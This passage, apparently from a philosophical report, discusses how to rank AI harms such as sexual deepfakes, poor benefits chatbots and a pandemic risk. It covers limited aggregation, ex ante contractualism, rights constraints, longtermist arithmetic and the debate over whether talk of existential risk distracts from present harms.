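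Voorhoeve's full rule avoids the circle here because it gives extra strength to the claims of the badly-off people in C. If the square root measures strength, the claims in A are too weak to count against those in B or C, and the order is C, B, A. But the circle returns if A affects two million people and a claim needs to be only 4% as strong as its strongest rival to count. The organisation could instead compare all three harms at once and disregard any claim that is too weak compared with B's. On the simpler measure, C would then come first. But if another charity dealt with B, the claims in A would count again, and the organisation would have to switch from C to A.

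The rule can also give one answer when two decisions are considered separately and the opposite answer when they are considered together. This can happen with the simple measure and the threshold of one tenth used earlier.

| Decision | First option prevents | Second option prevents | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | One loss of 60 points | Seven losses of 10 points | Second, by 70 to 60 |
| Two | Twenty losses of 10 points | 250 losses of 1 point | Second, by 250 to 200 |
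| Both together | The 60-point loss and the twenty 10-point losses | The seven 10-point losses and the 250 1-point losses | First, by 260 to 70 |

In the combined decision, the 250 small claims are up against a claim of 60 points and no longer count. A committee could therefore end up with a different programme if it approved projects one at a time than if it voted on the whole budget.

*Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* accepts that views of this kind cannot avoid such reversals, but denies that the reversals are devastating. Horton (2020), in *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio*, uses a related argument about risk to conclude that no partly aggregative view can be adequate. Wu (2021), in *Aggregation and Reductio*, replies that the trouble arises from principles about how a series of choices should fit together, not from risk, and Wu thinks those principles are mistaken.

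Wu may be right, and the two judgements that motivate limited aggregation are hard to give up. Some philosophers also think that a theory based on individual complaints can support these judgements. *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation* (Zhang, 2024) defends partial aggregation on this basis. But an organisation that uses the rule should fix its list of harms and its threshold beforehand, because otherwise someone can change the result by splitting a decision or adding an option.

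### When the victims are not yet known

D ranked first by final losses, although there is a 98% chance that nobody will suffer it. Fried argues that this way of counting complaints would forbid almost everything. If each person could foresee their own outcome, someone would reject nearly any principle that allowed a risk of death. A chatbot that answers questions about medicines for 50 million people will probably contribute to somebody's death. That person could reject a principle allowing the chatbot, even if it prevented many more deaths.

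In *Contractualism and social risk*, Frick (2015) proposes measuring complaints by people's prospects instead. Rüger explains this view, called ex ante contractualism, with Frick's example of a virus that will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One of two vaccines saves every child but paralyses one of each child's legs. The other gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death, so about 1,000 children will die. Judged by final losses, the first vaccine is better, because a child who dies has a greater complaint than one with a paralysed leg.

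Frick supports the second by considering one child at a time. Suppose, as Rüger does, that full health is worth 10 to Ann, life with a paralysed leg is worth 8, and death is worth 0. The first vaccine gives her 8 and the second gives her an expected 0.999 × 10 = 9.99, so someone who cared only about Ann would choose the second. The same is true of every other child. If Ann dies, the doctors can tell her parents that they did what was best for her, given what they knew. According to Rüger, Scanlon has moved away from judging complaints by final losses, and credits an earlier version of Frick's article.

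On Frick's view, D drops from first to last among the four harms. The pandemic has a 2% chance of happening, and if it does, each of the 100 million people has a 1% chance of being a victim. Each person's expected loss is therefore 0.02 × 0.01 × 70 = 0.014 points. If the victims of the other three harms can be identified beforehand, their expected losses equal their final losses.

| Harm | Total expected loss | Total with square roots | Largest final loss | Largest expected loss |
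|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000,000 | 60,000 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 300,000 | 26,000 | 60 | 60 |
| C | 500,000 | 65,500 | 10 | 10 |
| D | 1,400,000 | 167,300 | 70 | 0.014 |
| Order | D, A, C, B | D, C, A, B | D, B, C, A | B, C, A, D |

The last column depends heavily on who can be identified. If the victims of all four harms were drawn at random from the same 100 million people, each person would expect to lose 0.014 points from D, 0.01 from A, 0.005 from C and 0.003 from B. This matches the order by total harm, because each figure is the total divided by the population. Fried objects that when nobody knows who will suffer, ex ante views mostly reach the same answers as adding up harms, which contractualism was supposed to replace.

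Rüger objects that ignorance should not make so much difference. In his main example, a villain holds 26 hostages in glass boxes, one of ordinary glass and 25 of reinforced glass. Someone must tell him to shoot either at the ordinary box, which will kill the person inside, or at the other 25, which will leave those hostages slightly disfigured. If it is known that a hostage called Zeta is in the ordinary box, every contractualist would save her. But if the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being the one in the ordinary box. If an unharmed life is valued at 10, a disfigured one at 9.5 and death at 0, each hostage has better prospects if the villain shoots at the ordinary box (9.62 against 9.52). Frick's view then implies that one person should be allowed to die to spare 25 others a fairly minor injury.

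This is a serious objection for a ranking of AI harms, because a company often does not know who its victims will be. When it releases an image generator, it might know only that the 5,000 victims of B will come from 50 million women. Each woman's expected loss is then 0.006 points, and B falls from first place to last. The company could keep the complaints small by not finding out whom its users target. Frick partly answers this by excusing ignorance only when there are good reasons not to spend more on finding out. A company that could cheaply check which names people type into its generator would have no excuse.

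The opposite problem arises when one potential victim is known and the others are not. In another of Frick's cases, a mining company can rescue a trapped miner, Jones, or spend the money on making the mine safer for 100 others. The safety work would cut each person's risk of death from 3% to 1%, saving two lives on average. Frick would rescue Jones, because his complaint is far larger than anyone else's. *Treatment versus prevention in the fight against HIV/AIDS* discusses the same issue in medicine, where treating people who already have AIDS with drugs competes with prevention that may save more lives. With deepfakes, the similar choice is between helping a known victim get copies removed and preventing new pictures.

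With 1,000 other miners, the improvements would save 20 lives on average, and Frick concedes that his theory goes too far if it still favours Jones. In that case, he would count the greater loss of life as a separate reason. Rüger calls this ad hoc and points out that someone who judges by final losses could add the same exception. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, similarly concludes that ex ante contractualism may not be a complete ethics of risk, although it identifies considerations that any such ethics needs.

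Other contractualists would discount complaints differently. Steuwer, in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, uses the objective risk that each person faces instead of the risk estimated from limited information. If the pandemic would kill only people with a certain gene, each of them already faces the full 2% chance, even if nobody has tested them. Their expected loss is 1.4 points, which puts D third, ahead of A. A harm would then no longer rank lower just because nobody knows who is at risk, but an organisation would have to rank harms by facts it may not have.

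Zameska (2025), in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, argues that two acts with the same chance of killing someone can differ morally. One option is to fire a revolver with one of its six chambers loaded at a person, and the other is to destroy a closed box that has a one in six chance of containing somebody. Zameska would destroy the box, because contractualism requires people to justify their acts to actual individuals, and the box may be empty. This seems to give too little weight to the person who may be inside. If someone is there, they have as much to lose as the person facing the revolver, and our uncertainty about whether they existed is a poor justification to offer them.

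### What a rights constraint does to B and C

All these rules weigh one loss against another. A rights constraint is a limit that nobody may cross merely because the total benefit would be larger. The main argument for such limits is that they protect small groups. If we rank by total harm, B stays behind C until it has more than 8,333 victims, so 5,000 women would go unprotected because they are too few. If each woman has a right that others not make sexual pictures of her without her consent, B comes ahead of the bad chatbot in C even with only 5,000 victims.

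The "object formula", a principle of European and German law described by Orwat and colleagues, fits B well. It forbids treating people as mere objects for other people's ends, because this violates their dignity. Someone who makes a sexual deepfake uses another person's body in this way. However, Orwat and colleagues add that nobody has yet developed the idea of dignity far enough to give clear criteria for assessing AI systems. A court would find the formula easier to apply to a sexual deepfake than to, say, an unflattering cartoon of a politician.

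The effect on the ranking also depends on who is ranking the harms. A constraint mainly limits what people do themselves. The man who makes the picture plainly violates it, and a developer that knows what its users are doing and could easily stop them is at least an accomplice. That developer should deal with B first and then rank the other harms by total harm, which gives the order B, D, A, C. A charity that has nothing to do with image generators isn't violating anyone's rights by working on D. A government is somewhere between the developer and the charity. Orwat and colleagues hold that protecting fundamental rights is primarily the state's duty, so a regulator cannot dismiss B as somebody else's wrongdoing.

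C's ranking depends largely on why the service is poor. Suppose the agency's chatbot works badly in the languages that some ethnic minorities speak. This may be discrimination, although European law allows restrictions on equal treatment that are necessary and proportionate. If the agency could solve the problem by keeping a telephone line open, the restriction is probably unnecessary, and C ranks with B, ahead of D and A. If the chatbot serves everyone equally badly, and the 50,000 suffer more only because they depend on benefits, there may be no rights violation. Priority to the worse off is then a stronger reason to help them than rights are.

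Constraints are hardest to defend when respecting them would allow a disaster. The developer can often avoid this conflict by leaving a feature out, which costs revenue but takes nothing from the budget for D. When the conflict is unavoidable, many philosophers let the constraint give way above some threshold. Suppose it gives way when the expected loss from respecting it is ten times the expected loss it prevents. At a 2% probability, D's expected loss is less than five times that of B, so the constraint holds. At 5%, D's expected loss is 3,500,000 points, nearly 12 times that of B, so D comes first. It is hard to justify choosing ten rather than eight or 20. But it is harder to accept that even a slightly larger total can override a right, or that no total can.

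### Imposing a risk without consent

In D, the developer does not intend to hurt anyone, and most likely nobody will suffer. Still, releasing a model with a 2% chance of leading to a pandemic exposes 100 million people to a danger they did not agree to, and some would say this already violates their rights.

If people have a right only against the harm itself, the developer violates no rights unless the pandemic happens. But the developer has to decide whether to release before it knows whether the pandemic will happen, and the same release would violate a million people's rights or none, depending on luck. If people have a right against every risk they haven't agreed to, anyone who drives a car violates the rights of every pedestrian. Fried thinks that freedom to act and freedom from the risk of harm inevitably conflict, so no rule can protect both completely.

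A more workable view is that people have a right against risks that are too large or that others impose unfairly. Each person's risk of death from D is 0.02 × 0.01, or one in 5,000. At the US Department of Transportation's figure of $14.2 million per death, this risk is equivalent to a loss of $2,840 per person, or $284 billion for all 100 million. A company that took $2,840 from everybody without asking would clearly violate their rights, and imposing a risk of the same value seems no different.

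The usual defence of everyday risks is that the people who bear them also benefit. Pedestrians rely on ambulances and deliveries, so allowing traffic may be best for each of them, as the second vaccine was for Ann. The same defence would cover D if the model raised each person's expected wellbeing by more than 0.014 points. It might do so for many people, for example by helping to discover medicines. But the defence has to hold for everyone, including people who never use AI or who lose their jobs because of it. Orwat and colleagues note that there has been little discussion of how far the groups that benefit from AI differ from those that bear its risks.

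Compensation could make up part of the difference. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that Frick's view cannot explain why society owes anything to the victims of a risky but useful practice. If the practice was justifiable to each person beforehand, it is unclear what complaint the victims have once they are harmed. This seems to be a gap, since most people think an injured pedestrian has a claim even if traffic as a whole is justified. But compensation does little for D, because it would come too late for the people who died.

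Actual consent is even harder to get. A user who accepts a chatbot's terms of service agrees only for themselves, and most of the victims in the recorded incidents had not used the system. If everyone had to agree, one refusal among 100 million people would stop the release. People would also need to know what they were agreeing to, and experts disagree about how likely the harms are.

The people put at risk may also view the gamble differently from the developer. On average D kills 20,000 people, and none of the four rules in the table distinguishes it from a practice certain to kill 20,000 people drawn from the same population. Many people would still think D worse, because it could kill a million at once. Clatterbuck and colleagues review evidence that most people are averse to risk in most situations. A developer comfortable with such gambles would be imposing its attitude to risk on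 people who mostly don't share it.

Releasing the model without the agreement of the people it puts at risk is therefore not in itself a violation of rights, since most ordinary activities also impose risks on people who haven't agreed to them. It is much more likely to be a violation if the risk is as large as D and some of the people exposed get little in return. A legislature can sometimes accept a risk on behalf of its citizens without asking each of them, but it has no authority to accept one for people in other countries, whom a pandemic would also reach.

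## Weighing present harms against future catastrophes

Unlike people in other countries, people who have not been born yet cannot protest when a legislature accepts a risk on their behalf, even though a catastrophe could prevent them from ever existing. Some philosophers think the number of these possible people should settle most questions of priority. Other scholars reply that talk of future catastrophe already takes attention away from people whom AI is harming now.

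### The two sides

In May 2023, leading AI scientists and heads of AI companies signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The following month, *Nature* published an editorial urging readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The two sides often fail to engage with each other's concerns. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) mentions an interview in which Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google to speak about the danger of extinction, said that the researcher Timnit Gebru's ethical concerns were not "existentially serious".

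Gebru, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender are among the best-known researchers who put documented harms first. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues make a similar case. Researchers have already gathered plenty of evidence of discrimination, false information and exploited workers, but governments paid more attention to speculative catastrophes at the UK's AI Safety Summit and in the G7's talks on AI. The documented harms fall mostly on marginalised groups, who have little say in how companies build AI or how states regulate it. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* adds an objection from the global South that wealthy countries are "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering".

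Someone can accept the case for prioritising present harms and still believe that catastrophe is possible. A woman whose colleagues are passing round a faked picture of her is suffering now, and people know roughly how to help her. But nobody can check whether a programme to prevent extinction has worked.

Those who put catastrophe first include Hinton and the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord. Their best argument is that a society that handles early deepfakes badly can learn to handle later ones better, but nobody can learn from an extinction. Anyone who waits until a harm is well documented will therefore always act too late to prevent extinction. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) responds to the *Nature* editorial by asking why people should not care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them.

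Discrimination could continue for decades and a catastrophe could happen soon, so it is misleading to describe this as a dispute between the near term and the long term, as people often do. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) examines two works from the same year, "AI 2027" and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to El Louadi, both claim that superintelligent AI will almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade. Both depend on three steps: AI rapidly improves itself, becomes superintelligent and turns out to have lethal goals. If, for illustration, each step had a 50% chance of happening once the previous ones had, the chance of all three would be 12.5%. That is far from almost certain, but it would put extinction at the top of nearly any ranking by expected harm.

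### The longtermist argument

In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue that the most important feature of our actions today is their effect on the far future, by which they mean everything more than about a century from now.

The simplest version of the arithmetic assumes, following Greaves and MacAskill's 2019 draft, a 1% chance that humanity lasts until the Earth becomes uninhabitable, in about a billion years, with ten billion people living in each century. A billion years is ten million centuries, so the expected number of future people is 1% × 10⁷ × 10¹⁰ = 10¹⁵, or a quadrillion. Cutting the risk of extinction by one in a billion would then save 10¹⁵ ÷ 10⁹ = 1,000,000 lives on average.

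The 2021 paper compares spending on malaria bed nets with spending on preventing a catastrophe. Bed nets save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. The table shows how many lives $100 would save on average if spent on preventing a catastrophe, for three estimates of how many people will live in the future. The lowest estimate assumes that humanity stays on Earth and that nobody creates conscious digital minds.

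| Use of $100 | 10¹⁴ future people | 10¹⁸ future people | 10²⁴ future people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting asteroids | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 300,000 |
| Preventing pandemics | 0.02 | 200 | 200 million |
| AI safety and policy | 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |

Greaves and MacAskill prefer the highest estimate. They reach such large numbers because even a small chance of a huge future population dominates the average. For example, a 0.01% chance that humanity fills the Milky Way contributes 10³² people by itself.

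On the lowest estimate, only AI safety does better than bed nets, and its figure has the weakest support. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that no hard quantitative evidence exists for it. They assume at least a 0.1% chance that AI causes a catastrophe as bad as extinction this century, and that $1 billion would prevent 1% of such catastrophes. Together, these assumptions imply that $1 billion would reduce the risk by one in 100,000. AI safety would still match bed nets if that figure were 4,000 times too high, but nobody knows whether the error is larger than that.

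### Fanaticism, existing people and effects that fade

One objection is that this reasoning is fanatical, because it gives up large and nearly certain benefits for a tiny chance of an enormous one. Greaves and MacAskill describe a choice between saving a thousand people for certain and taking a one in a trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble saves a million people on average, but it will almost certainly save no one, and most of us would choose to save the thousand.

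Their first reply uses a series of gambles devised by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas. The series starts with a certain benefit, and each later gamble offers a slightly smaller chance of a much larger prize. Every step looks like an improvement, but the series ends with a tiny chance of an enormous prize. Anyone who refuses that last gamble must reject one of the steps, and so must hold that no prize, however large, could make up for some slight drop in the odds.

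Greaves and MacAskill's second reply is that the chances are not so small. People wear seat belts on a 500-mile drive, when their risk of dying is about one in a million, and $1 billion of AI safety spending would have a one in 100,000 chance of preventing catastrophe. But this comparison leaves out the cost. A seat belt costs a driver almost nothing, whereas the $1 billion could instead buy bed nets that would save about 250,000 people. Greaves and MacAskill also concede that a single donor's chance of preventing catastrophe might be one in ten billion, and they list fanaticism among the weakest points in their case.

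Other critics appeal to duties towards people who already exist. If we compare individual complaints, a child who will otherwise die of malaria has a much stronger one than any future person, whose chance of benefiting is tiny. Greaves and MacAskill answer that the same reasoning would excuse people from voting or fighting in the Second World War, because these acts also make little difference to any one person. It would also weaken the duty to limit climate change, since climate policy affects which people will be born. But they admit that voting does not require anyone to abandon identified people whom they could have saved, which is a large difference that their reply does not remove.

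Their argument for a duty to the far future also applies only to actions that violate no serious moral constraint. A developer therefore cannot use it to excuse the sexual deepfakes that its own product makes.

Some people care about making lives go well but see no value in creating additional happy people. Thornley notes in *Summary*, a short account of the paper, that extinction is much less bad on this view because people who never exist lose nothing. Longtermists can answer that AI may also determine how well future people live. A dictator with superintelligent AI could suppress every rebellion and hand power to a machine with the same goals, leaving billions of people to live badly for a very long time.

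The same example helps answer the doubt that anyone can affect the far future. Greaves and MacAskill accept that the effects of most acts fade, but argue that extinction and permanent dictatorship would perpetuate themselves, so an act that makes either less likely has lasting effects. That seems right in principle, but it is hard to know which acts these are. Research that makes models safer, for example, may also make them more useful and bring forward the release of more dangerous ones.

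### Thorstad's corrections

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) accepts most of the longtermists' values but disputes their calculations. One mistake is to treat a reduction in the total risk over humanity's whole future as a reduction in the risk this century. Bostrom calculated that with 10¹⁶ future lives at stake, lowering the risk of extinction by one in 100 million is worth 100 million lives. This holds only if the reduction applies to the total risk over the next billion years. For humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of surviving that long, the risk in each century must average only about two in a million. Many longtermists put the risk this century at 15% to 20%, roughly 100,000 times higher.

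Other risks to humanity matter for the same reason. If we escape an AI catastrophe this century and something else kills everybody in the next, we have gained one century rather than a billion years. Suppose ten billion people live in each century, and every later century has the same risk of extinction. If that risk is 20%, humanity would survive four more centuries on average after this one, so saving this century gains five centuries, or 50 billion lives. The next table repeats the calculation for lower risks. Its last column uses Greaves and MacAskill's figures for what AI safety spending achieves.

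| Risk in each later century | Lives saved by cutting this century's risk by one in a billion | Lives saved per $100 of AI safety spending |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 0.05 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 1 |
| 0.001% | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

The million lives from the simple sum appear only in the last row. At a 20% risk, AI safety saves only twice as many lives as bed nets, and a modest error in the other guesses would reverse the ranking. People who expect humanity to remain in great danger therefore have less reason to prevent any one catastrophe.

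Thorstad recalculates a published estimate for a $250 billion programme against engineered and natural pandemics. One of the three models behind that estimate gave a cost of $18 to $50 per year of life saved. If the programme works only in this century, that cost rises to between $35,000 and $100,000 with a total extinction risk of 20% per century, and to between $1,800 and $5,000 with a total risk of 1%. The best global health charities save a year of life for about $100. Under the most optimistic of the three models, however, the programme still costs less than that at a 1% risk, at $13 to $50.

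The third mistake is assuming that the population will stay large. Under standard demographic models, it has a significant chance of falling well below one billion, in which case each century saved would contain fewer lives.

Longtermists have a reply to the first two corrections. Ord and others think we live in a "time of perils", in which risks are high but will soon fall permanently to a very low level. If there is a 1% chance of this, and humanity then lasts a billion years, the expected number of future people returns to 10¹⁵. Thorstad mostly leaves this hypothesis aside in the paper. The corrections therefore do not refute longtermism, but they show that it depends on a forecast about the safety of distant centuries, for which there can be very little evidence.

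### Counting only people now alive

Someone can reject the longtermist argument entirely and still prioritise preventing catastrophe. Extinction would kill all of the roughly eight billion people alive today. If spending $1 billion lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe that severe by one in 100,000, it saves 80,000 lives on average, at $12,500 each. Bed nets save a life for about a third of that. But the US Department of Transportation values preventing a death at $14.2 million, which makes saving 80,000 people worth more than $1.1 trillion. A government that uses that value to decide its road safety spending has ample reason to spend money on AI safety too.

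Whether spending on AI safety saves more lives than spending on bed nets depends on the chance of catastrophe. Greaves and MacAskill chose 0.1% to be cautious, though the surveys they cite tend to put it between 1% and 10%. If the chance is 1% and spending reduces it by the same proportion, $1 billion spent on AI safety saves an expected 800,000 people now alive, more than the same sum spent on bed nets. The two are equal at a chance of about 0.3%.

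These sums overstate the loss if the catastrophe comes late in the century, because most people now alive will have died by then. They also leave out catastrophes that kill many people but not everyone. The hypothetical pandemic in the previous section ranked first by total expected loss, even though it would kill only a million people and the calculation counted no future generations.

This argument avoids several of the objections to longtermism because it doesn't depend on a view about people who may never exist or a forecast about distant centuries. The worry about tiny probabilities remains, since on the cautious figures spending $1 billion would still have a 99.999% chance of making no difference. But most of the disagreement is now about facts, such as how likely a catastrophe is in the next few decades and how much anyone can do to prevent it. This is the better argument for most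 companies and governments to consider, because their customers and voters are alive now.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics say that warnings about extinction take attention that present harms need. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks this distraction claim into steps. In one version, talk of extinction makes AI sound powerful and attracts investment, which distracts from present harms. But ChatGPT's success may explain both the investment and the talk, and investment need not distract from present harms. The paper finds more merit in the worry about technology executives who oppose regulation and promote self-regulation, though it questions whether talk of extinction made them prominent.

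Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of existential risk distract the public from AI's immediate harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants read five headlines with short introductions. Depending on their group, these were all about extinction, immediate harms such as bias and false information, or AI's benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

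Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large the impact would be. The table compares people who read the extinction headlines with the control group.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe (1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
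| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |

After correction for the many tests, only the two effects on catastrophe and the +0.18 in Study 1 were statistically significant. The −0.42, the only result that favours the distraction claim, narrowly missed significance and did not replicate in the larger third study. In that study, people also rated immediate harms as more likely than catastrophe, whichever headlines they had read.

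This is good evidence that a few headlines about extinction do not make people care less about present harms, but weaker evidence about the effect of months of such coverage. Participants could also give every risk in the table a ten, but a foundation with $10 million cannot give $10 million to each of two causes, and a parliament that spends a week on one bill has a week less for another. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* therefore goes too far in treating the experiments as proof that the distraction claim is untrue. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review from September 2026, is more careful, accepting that the experiments count against distraction in individuals but leaving open what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators.

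There is little evidence on whether talk of extinction has diverted funding and policy from present harms, and most of it dates from 2023, when such talk first became common. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued that October after months of such talk, covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. But at the UK's AI summit in November 2023, three of the four sessions on risk dealt with dangers related to catastrophe, and only one with matters such as democracy and fairness. The organisers said that existing national and international processes were better suited to the other harms.

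None of this shows what would have happened if nobody had talked about extinction. The Ford Foundation might have given more, or it might have given less because AI would have seemed less important. A proper test would compare funders or legislatures that came under pressure over extinction risk at different times, to see whether their spending on other AI harms changed afterwards.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), some of whom work for advocacy groups, argue that talk of extinction has not produced lasting public engagement, partly because people avoid thinking about death. Public concern grows more when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. Someone who mainly fears catastrophe might therefore win more support for regulating AI by talking about present harms.

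### Decisive and accumulative catastrophe

Both sides usually picture a catastrophe as a single event. Kasirzadeh calls this the decisive kind, in which something abrupt, such as a takeover by a superintelligent AI, kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions weaken society over the years, until a shock it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse. Climate change builds up in a similar way, since no single emission does much damage.

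The mechanism has four stages. First, a disturbance occurs, such as a faulty model or a wave of false news. It then spreads to whatever depends on the affected part. Next, the effects amplify each other, for instance when other AI systems build on false information. Finally, the growing pressure pushes the system past a threshold, and it changes abruptly.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with an imagined 2040 in which deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made reasonable public debate nearly impossible. Criminals use networks of hijacked household devices to attack power grids, and small laboratories use AI to design pathogens. Governments watch everyone, so people censor themselves. Automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, without creating enough new ones. A society that distrusts its government and its news would find it much harder to cope with a pandemic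 or a failed power grid.

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) had already argued that present harms from AI can make other existential risks worse. If so, even people who care only about catastrophe have a reason to work on false information and surveillance, and those already working on these harms should take catastrophe seriously. Kasirzadeh thinks the accumulative view can reconcile the two camps. Li and colleagues cite accumulation as one reason for studying harms that have already happened.

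The reconciliation is only partial, because present harms differ greatly in how much they weaken society. Suppose, with invented numbers, that sexual deepfakes cause 300,000 points of harm a year, political disinformation causes 100,000, and a collapse would cause seven billion. If a year of disinformation raises the chance of collapse by one in 10,000, that adds 700,000 points of expected harm, and disinformation ranks above deepfakes. If it raises the chance by one in 100,000, it adds only 70,000, and deepfakes still rank higher. Nobody can measure a probability that small. Ranking present harms only by their contribution to collapse would also give little weight to most victims of deepfakes, because their suffering doesn't threaten any institution.

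A scenario shows how a collapse could happen, but not how likely it is. Societies also repair themselves, for example by passing laws, retraining workers and learning to distrust fake videos. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries, and leaves it to other work to determine where the threshold lies. The accumulative view therefore gives funders concerned about catastrophe a good reason to study how present harms interact, but a weaker reason to move most of their money to those harms.

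### Measures that serve both aims

Some measures help with both kinds of harm. If developers have to report serious incidents and publish their test results, regulators can learn about both wrong medical advice and dangerous abilities. Better protection for hospital computers helps patients now and makes one of the failures in Kasirzadeh's scenario less likely. A developer that can detect and block users who make sexual deepfakes can use much of the same system against users who want help with a pathogen.

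Other measures compete with each other. A biologist who tests models for knowledge of pathogens cannot usefully work on getting faked pictures removed from websites, so a company has to decide which specialists to hire. Laws can also miss one of the aims. A law that covers only the most capable models leaves out a small image generator that runs on a laptop, and a ban on tools for making sexual deepfakes does not help prevent pandemics.

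Preventing one harm can cause another. If a company scans private conversations for signs of a planned attack, it may prevent a catastrophe, but it also reads a great deal about innocent people's health and politics. On the accumulative view, that surveillance could contribute to a collapse. Keeping a model's weights secret makes misuse harder, but leaves more power with the few companies that have such models.

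An organisation that wants to satisfy both sides may prevent less harm by funding only measures that serve both aims than by splitting its budget between specialised projects. Greaves and MacAskill cite a warning against "surprising and suspicious convergence", the belief that the best way to achieve one aim is also the best way to achieve a quite different one. Suppose a budget could pay for either a service that removes deepfakes, which would prevent 100 units of present harm, or a laboratory safety programme, which would prevent 100 units of expected harm from catastrophe. An incident-reporting scheme at the same price would prevent 40 units of each. If half the money achieves half the effect, splitting the budget between the two specialised projects would prevent 50 units of each, so the reporting scheme is the worse choice even for someone who cares equally about both aims.

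## Choosing where action does most good

In the reporting scheme example, the better choice depended on how much harm each budget would prevent. A severity ranking does not show this, because there may be no known way to reduce a severe harm. Here, priority for action means the expected harm prevented per unit of cost.

Suppose a million dollars would remove either 1% of a harm of 1,000 units or 50% of a harm of 100 units. (The numbers in this section's worked examples are invented.) The money would prevent 10 units of the larger harm or 50 units of the smaller one. Although the larger harm is ten times as bad, the money would do five times as much good if it were spent on reducing the smaller one.

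### Tractability and neglectedness

Tractability is how much of a harm can be prevented with a given amount of effort. Neglectedness is how little money and work a problem already gets. Neglectedness matters because people usually take the best opportunities first, so money spent later tends to achieve less.

*A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, combines these ideas in a formula that multiplies a problem's scale, solvability and neglectedness. Solvability means the share of the problem that a proportional increase in resources would solve. The table applies the formula to the example, assuming that the larger harm already gets $50 million a year and the smaller one $1 million.

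| | Larger harm | Smaller harm |
|---|---|---|
| Scale: units prevented by removing 1% of the harm | 10 | 1 |
| Solvability: share removed by a 1% rise in spending | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Neglectedness: rise in spending from an extra $1 million | 2% | 100% |
| Units prevented by an extra $1 million | 10 | 50 |

Doubling the money would remove half of either harm. The smaller one comes first only because it gets so little now.

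Someone who knows what the next million in funding would achieve would count neglectedness twice by adding a bonus for it. *Against neglectedness* argues that 80,000 Hours and its allies give the factor too much weight. 80,000 Hours accepts that neglect is a good sign only if other people have bad reasons for it. For example, funders may ignore a tool for detecting cloned voices because they have never heard of it, or because they have tested it and found that it doesn't work.

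The scores are also very rough. Taken literally, they imply that working on some problems is 10,000 times as effective as working on others, which 80,000 Hours does not believe. It treats a gap of about thirtyfold or less as a close call, so if the figures in the table were rough guesses, a fivefold gap would be too small to rank one option above another. The expert survey cannot supply better figures, because its mitigation scenario does not separate a risk's tractability from its initial severity.

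### When the larger harm should come first

The order can change if the larger harm is irreversible. Suppose the organisation will get a second million next year, when it will be too late to act on the larger harm but the same money could still undo 45 of the 50 units of the smaller one. If it starts with the smaller harm, it prevents 50 units in all, because nobody knows how to prevent the rest of that harm. If it starts with the larger harm, it prevents 10 units this year and undoes 45 next year, for a total of 55. With only one million to spend, it should still choose the smaller harm.

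Open-weight models raise this timing problem because checks before release can prevent harm that nobody can undo once people have downloaded the model. An analyst who has already rated a harm as more severe because it is permanent should not raise that rating again, but the release deadline is a separate reason to act early.

Early work can also make later work more effective. Suppose instead that the larger harm can wait, and that the first million spent on it pays for research that lets each later million remove 10% of it. With one million, the organisation still prevents the most harm by working on the smaller harm. With two million, it prevents more by spending everything on the larger harm (10 + 100 = 110 units) than by spending a million on each (60 units). The research is therefore worth funding first only if more money will follow, whether from the organisation or from someone else.

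80,000 Hours thinks diminishing returns are the norm, so anyone who expects increasing returns should be able to explain what the research would make easier. But it points out that work on an unexplored problem may show it to be easier than people thought.

### What cost-effectiveness leaves out

The calculation leaves out who caused the harm. Suppose the developer of an image generator could spend a million dollars to stop its users from making sexual deepfakes, or prevent twice as much harm by giving the money to a health charity. The calculated benefit comes out higher for the charity, but the women in the pictures could fairly object that the company owes them protection from its own product.

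Saeri and colleagues asked their expert panel to judge who was responsible for each risk by considering who ought to act, who is able to, and who contributes to the harm. For most risks, the panel gave the most responsibility to governance bodies and the developers of general-purpose AI. It judged users and the public to be the most vulnerable, but minimally or moderately responsible.

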